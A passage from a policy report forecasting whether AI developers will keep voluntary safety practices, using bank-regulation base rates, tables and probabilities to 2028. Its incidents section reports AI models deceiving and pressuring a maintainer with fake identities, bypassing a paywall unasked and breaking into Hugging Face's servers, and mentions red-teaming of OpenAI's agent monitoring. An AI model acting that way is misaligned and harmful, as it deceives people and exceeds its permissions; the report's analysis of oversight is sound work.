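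The public sentence was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

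Five days after that review, Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's review may have prompted the statement, or Anthropic may have reached the same view on its own. Securities law also puts pressure on developers, separately from AI regulation, because a company that sells shares can face lawsuits and penalties if it misleads investors about a serious risk. It would still apply if Congress overrode every state AI law, but it protects investors, so it covers dangers to the public only where they might also hurt the company.

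#### Britain tests OpenAI's models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to demand a model either, yet OpenAI gave it an unusually revealing version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the institute tested the model from November 10 to 13, 2026, with its protections against hacking switched off.

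The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which took five months to build. In earlier tests, the institute had planted a weak point for models to find. This time it planted none, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

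OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest level in its framework, and an independent body's test results supported the same rating. The framework requires safeguards against a critical ability even during development, so a developer has a financial reason to rate its models lower. Outside testing can add a check on the developer's own rating to a system card.

The public could not read the results before using the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the test, and AISI published its findings about two weeks later, on December 1. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI cautions that the results do not apply to the public version, which runs with its safeguards on. The test therefore shows what the model can do without those safeguards, but not how well they work. AISI expects to test other developers' models too.

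### Incidents that companies disclose

There is little data on public incident reporting from 2023 and 2024 for comparison. The White House promises covered sharing information about risks among companies and with governments, but not keeping a public record of incidents. Wang and colleagues found evidence that seven of the 16 companies belonged to a forum that shared such risk information. The Transparency Index added questions about reporting security incidents and misuse only in 2025.

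In 2026, by contrast, developers made some embarrassing incidents public. Anthropic disclosed that during a UK government test, Claude Mythos 5 had invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute that ran the test investigated and said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic also confirmed that Claude, without being asked, had got around a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia during an internal project. Bot Mutiny summarises both cases. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, METR published a short independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

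California's law probably did not require the companies to publish any of this, because the reports it requires go to the state and mostly concern actual harm. The disclosures are therefore better evidence of voluntary openness than a framework or system card published in the same year.

However, all three incidents involved outsiders. The maintainer, Georgia's officials and Hugging Face could each have disclosed what happened, so staying silent might have harmed the developer more than speaking first. An incident that happens entirely on a company's own computers is a better test of openness, but outsiders can't know how many of these go unreported. If a developer publishes five incidents one year and fifteen the next, its models may be misbehaving more often, or it may be hiding less.

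OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spend three weeks looking for ways around the monitoring of the company's internal AI agents. They reported weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not checked. METR would need OpenAI's permission to do so, whereas a bank examiner who found a comparable weakness could return to see whether the bank had fixed it.

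## Forecasting what AI developers will keep

Of 23 safety practices, banks and AI developers kept nine, scaled back nine and dropped five. In the table, a promise counts as voluntary if the firm could lawfully withdraw it.

| Practice | Kind | Outcome | Legal status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committees, banks with $10–50 billion, from 2018 | Standing structure | Kept | Voluntary |
| Full-time chief risk officers, same banks | Standing structure | Kept | Voluntary |
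| Yearly stress tests, same banks | Recurring practice | Kept | Voluntary |
| Outside advice, auditing and data processing, banks with $50–250 billion, 2018–2020 | Recurring practice | Scaled back | Partly compulsory |
| Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer, 2022 | Standing structure | Scaled back (post vacant for months) | Compulsory |
| Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity stress test, 2022 | Recurring practice | Scaled back | Compulsory |
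| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2024 | Standing structure | Dropped | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, 2024 | Standing structure | Dropped | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, 2026 | Standing structure | Dropped | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2026 | Standing structure | Scaled back (disputed) | Voluntary |
| Published safety frameworks, 2024–2025 | Recurring practice | Kept | Voluntary |
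| System cards at Google, OpenAI and xAI, 2025 | Recurring practice | Scaled back | Voluntary |
| System cards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Recurring practice | Kept | Compulsory |
| Outside testing, 2025–2026 | Recurring practice | Kept | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's tests for disinformation, 2025 | Recurring practice | Scaled back | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's monitoring of training, 2026 | Recurring practice | Kept | Voluntary |
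| OpenAI's 20% computing pledge, 2023–2024 | Promise | Scaled back | Voluntary |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2025 | Promise | Dropped | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's promise on "high" risk models, 2025 | Conditional promise | Scaled back | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's level 3 security standard, 2025 | Conditional promise | Scaled back | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Conditional promise | Dropped | Voluntary |
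| Google DeepMind's threshold promise, 2024–2026 | Conditional promise | Kept | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's promise on "critical" models, 2026 | Conditional promise | Kept | Voluntary |

The list leaves out changes in the risks firms took, such as Silicon Valley Bank's removal of its hedges, and staffing plans whose results nobody has reported.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even while the company is developing a "critical" model. This promise is unusual because the situation it covers has occurred. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and the company's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. That summer OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. According to OpenAI, its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

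OpenAI could have rewritten this promise as the trigger approached, as Anthropic did with its own, but it tightened its safeguards instead. It had a strong reason to do so apart from the promise, because one of its models had just broken into Hugging Face's servers.

| Kind of practice | Kept | Scaled back | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing structures | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Recurring practices | 5 | 4 | 0 |
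| Promises | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Recurring practices survived better than the decision rule predicted, since no firm dropped one entirely. Standing structures survived less well than predicted, but only at OpenAI, which kept none of its four teams intact. Firms weakened or dropped five of the seven promises.

Two of these classifications are debatable. Google DeepMind once mentioned a possible hold but now relies on an internal body's approval, which some readers would call scaled back. OpenAI says its Preparedness team still exists. If so, the team belongs under "kept".

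### Turning counts into probabilities

A practice that firms dropped in none of nine cases could still be dropped in the tenth. Laplace's rule of succession allows for this. If something happened k times in n cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. With no real cases, the rule gives 50%. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

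Firms weakened or dropped five of seven promises (71%). Laplace's rule of succession therefore puts the chance that they will weaken or drop the next one at (5 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 67%. For a recurring practice, the rule gives a 9% chance (1/11) that firms will drop it and a 45% chance (5/11) that they will scale it back.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but these aren't. Nine of the 17 AI cases come from OpenAI, and two of those nine come from the same revision of its framework. Developers also copy each other. GovAI notes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worries that others will use its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. If the seven promises provide only as much information as two independent cases, k becomes 10/7 and n becomes 2. The estimate then falls to 61%, closer to the 50% that the rule gives when there are no cases.

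Selection matters even more for safety teams, because journalists report a team's closure but seldom write that a team carried on as usual. The three closures out of four in the table are therefore weak evidence of how long an average team lasts. Counting years avoids part of this problem. OpenAI closed at least one safety team in two of the three years from 2024 to 2026, and none in 2025. The rule gives a 3/5, or 60%, chance of a closure in 2027. If 2027 passes without one, the record becomes two years out of four, and the chance for 2028 is 3/6, or 50%. The chance of no closure in either year is 40% × 50%, or 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of at least one.

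Most of the AI cases also involved no repeal of a law, so they are better evidence of how practices fare when the law is weak than of what a sudden loosening would do.

### How AI developers differ from banks

Bank supervisors have legal powers and trained examiners. The nearest US equivalent for AI is a voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with the White House on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

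The Super Intelligence Force, a task force, deals with the companies but has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

AI developers have no real supervisor, which makes it easier for them to scale back work that outsiders can't see, such as how thoroughly they test. For the same reason, repeal should change their behaviour less than it would change a bank's. Some of the pressure on developers comes from possible future rules. In May 2026, sources at top AI companies said the companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). A lasting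 federal override of state law would remove some of that motive too.

AI developers compete more intensely than banks do, which puts them under pressure to avoid anything that delays a release. This makes them more likely to drop long tests and promises to pause, but it hardly affects whether they keep a published framework, since leaving one on a website takes little effort.

The outcome is also harder to predict because there are so few developers at the frontier. A handful of companies can agree on a common standard, so that none of them loses customers by following it. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through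 which US brokers regulate themselves. But if one large developer left such an arrangement, the others would have an immediate reason to follow.

AI researchers can change employers more easily than most bank staff, and the threat of resignations gives managers a reason not to cut safety jobs openly. On balance, this mobility helps preserve the total number of safety jobs, but it makes individual teams less stable, because a team that loses its leader and half its members is easy to close.

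AI developers have a reason to keep safety work when customers notice its effects. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email soon notices if the agent ignores instructions, whereas a bank's depositors never notice a good stress test. Training a model to follow instructions and report honestly on its work also makes it better to use, so a developer would pay for much of this work even without regulation. Customer demand gives developers little reason to keep safety research on biological weapons, because the likely victims aren't the customers.

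Securities law gives a company that sells shares a reason to report known dangers accurately, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer setting goals, like those in Anthropic's safety roadmap, to making promises.

Compared with the base rates, these differences make outside testing and monitoring somewhat safer, and promises to delay a product less safe.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

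The probabilities from here on are this report's own estimates, made by starting from the base rates and adjusting for the differences between AI developers and banks by judgement rather than by formula.

The forecasts depend on what happens to the law. In the first condition, "override", Congress or the courts stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their frontier AI laws by the end of 2027, and no comparable federal duties replace them. In the second, "duties remain", binding duties on the largest developers stay at least as strong as in December 2026, whether they come from the states or Congress.

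A federal override of state AI laws has about a 5% chance of happening. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as Smith and her co-authors note, and the bills that would suspend state laws also add federal duties. The draft that Roll Call covered in June would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and House Democrats still rejected it within hours. The White House can't easily override state laws alone either, as the privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Part of the 5% is the chance that the courts side with the administration.

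The second condition is about 85% likely. The remaining 10% covers outcomes in between, such as a court striking down one state's law or an override that comes too late in 2028 to have much effect.

The European Union's duties would continue under an override, so even then the developers would not be free of binding rules.

| Forecast | Override | Duties remain |
|---|---|---|
| On December 31, 2028, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have a safety framework online that they have updated or reaffirmed since mid-2027 | 75% | 92% |
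| During 2028, all five publish a system card within a week of releasing any model they call their most capable | 35% | 65% |
| During 2028, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let outsiders test a new top model before release, and someone publishes the findings | 75% | 90% |
| OpenAI confirms in 2027 or 2028 that it has closed at least one named safety team | 80% | 75% |
| At the end of 2028, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI together have more than 373 full-time safety staff | 85% | 92% |
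| On the same date, those staff are less than 3.4% of the four companies' employees | 65% | 55% |
| By the end of 2028, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has weakened or removed a safeguard tied to a capability threshold | 90% | 75% |

#### Frameworks and system cards

If the 9% base rate for dropping a recurring practice applies, any one framework has about a 91% chance of surviving. The forecast requires all five to survive, which is less likely, but because developers tend to act alike, the chance is higher than multiplying the five probabilities would suggest. Keeping a framework online takes almost no effort, and removing it would attract attention. The forecast also requires an update because a company is more likely to leave an old version up for years than to remove it, although state law makes that neglect riskier.

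Developers are more likely to fall behind on system cards because writing one can delay a launch. Google and xAI both missed the one-week limit in 2025. California's fines are too small to rule out more late cards. One late card from any of the five companies during the year would make the forecast wrong. A developer can also say that a model is not at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, so the forecast covers only models that their developer calls its most capable.

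#### Outside testing

Developers have been adding outside testers without being legally required to. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has promised a full outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. It says it has now met its threshold for such models, so it should soon have to act on this promise.

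Testing also helps developers sell models to cautious customers and satisfy the federal government, which wants to know what the models can do in a conflict. Developers would still have these reasons to test after an override. The forecast doesn't cover how thorough the testing will be, so two weeks of access and a summary that the developer can edit would be enough to make it true.

#### Safety teams and staff

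The forecast for team closures starts from the 80% probability that Laplace's rule gives for OpenAI over two years. None of the state laws requires a developer to have a particular team, so overriding them changes the forecast little. It is slightly lower if the laws' duties remain, because auditors would probably ask who now does a closed team's work.

A closure and a rise in headcount could easily happen together. The starting figures of 373 people and 3.4% come from Olson. In November 2026, Anthropic alone was moving over 100 people to safety and security work. If at least half of them count as safety staff, the total has already passed 420.

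The share of employees who work on safety is likely to fall, since much of the recent hiring has been in sales. If the four companies grew to 25,000 employees by the end of 2028, they would need about 850 safety staff to keep the share at 3.4%. Automation could raise or lower it, since AI systems may take over some safety work but also some other jobs.

Both headcount forecasts need somebody to repeat the count with Olson's definition. If nobody does, they can't be scored.

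#### Promises tied to thresholds

If each of three developers has a 67% chance of weakening a promise, the chance that at least one does so is 96% if they decide independently and 67% if they always act together. They influence each other, but not that strongly, so about 85% is a sensible starting point. Under an override, weaker law and rivalry raise the estimate to 90%. If duties remain, the estimate falls to 75%, because new federal duties could set a minimum that developers cannot avoid by rewriting their promises.

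The next test of this forecast is OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). A conditional promise is most at risk when its conditions are about to be met. Yet the revision may make some requirements stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A large rewrite could well add that requirement while loosening another, which would match the forecast.

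Anthropic's remaining promise to keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons looks more likely to last than most. The company has already built the filters and pays to run them, and GovAI found that the 2026 rewrite did not lower any existing protection. The promises that developers have weakened were mostly ones whose main cost was still to come.

### The White House deadlines

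Some forecasts can be checked within weeks. The September 2026 accord had no dates, but in early December the six companies agreed to several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
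| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

There is a 70% chance that at least five of the six companies will have announced by January 31, 2027 that they have hired an auditor. Hiring one is cheap and quick, and a company that didn't would stand out. There is only about a 30% chance that at least three of the auditors' reports will be public, even in summary, by the end of 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the audits, and an unpublished audit satisfies the pledge. The White House's 2023 commitments are a fair precedent, since researchers later found public evidence for only about half of what the signatories had promised.

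The team and the board committee are standing structures, much like those Dodd-Frank required of banks. Companies that set them up this winter may keep them after the White House loses interest. But banks that formed a risk committee only because they had to showed no fall in risk afterwards, so having a committee should be treated as only weak evidence that a company has reduced risk.

### Other people's expectations

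Two published reactions to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite can be compared with these forecasts, although neither gives probabilities. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders now expected the company to make some effort on safety, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans". The six-week delay in November is evidence against at least the strongest form of that view. The forecasts for system cards and thresholds are closer to the sceptics' view, while the one for outside testing is more hopeful.

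GovAI hoped other developers would copy Anthropic's risk reports but feared they would copy only the weaker promises. Google DeepMind's update two months later was an improvement overall, so the fear has not clearly come true. OpenAI's revision will be a better test.

The forecast that AI safety staff will grow is also far more confident than what bank executives told EY about their own risk staff. This is mainly because AI developers are growing quickly while large banks are cutting jobs.

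### Early signs

The table shows how several events in 2027 should change the forecasts.

| Event | Change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's new framework keeps every existing safeguard | Weakening of a threshold promise falls to 80% under an override and 60% if duties remain |
| Anthropic publishes no new risk report by the end of February 2027, or publishes a heavily redacted one without an outside review | Outside testing falls to 60% and 80% |
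| OpenAI ends its on-site assessments, or an assessor leaves over limits on what it may publish | Outside testing falls to 55% and 75% |
| California fines a developer for a late or missing safety report | Timely system cards rise to 75% if duties remain |
| A committee of Congress approves a bill that overrides state laws and adds no federal duties | The chance of an override rises from 5% to 15% |
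| A developer holds back a finished model for over a month because of an outside tester's findings | Weakening of a threshold promise falls by about 10 points in both conditions |

The February date follows from Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, since its last one came out in August 2026. Missing the deadline would be a small breach but an informative one, because the company set the schedule itself and publishing an honest report on time would not help any rival.
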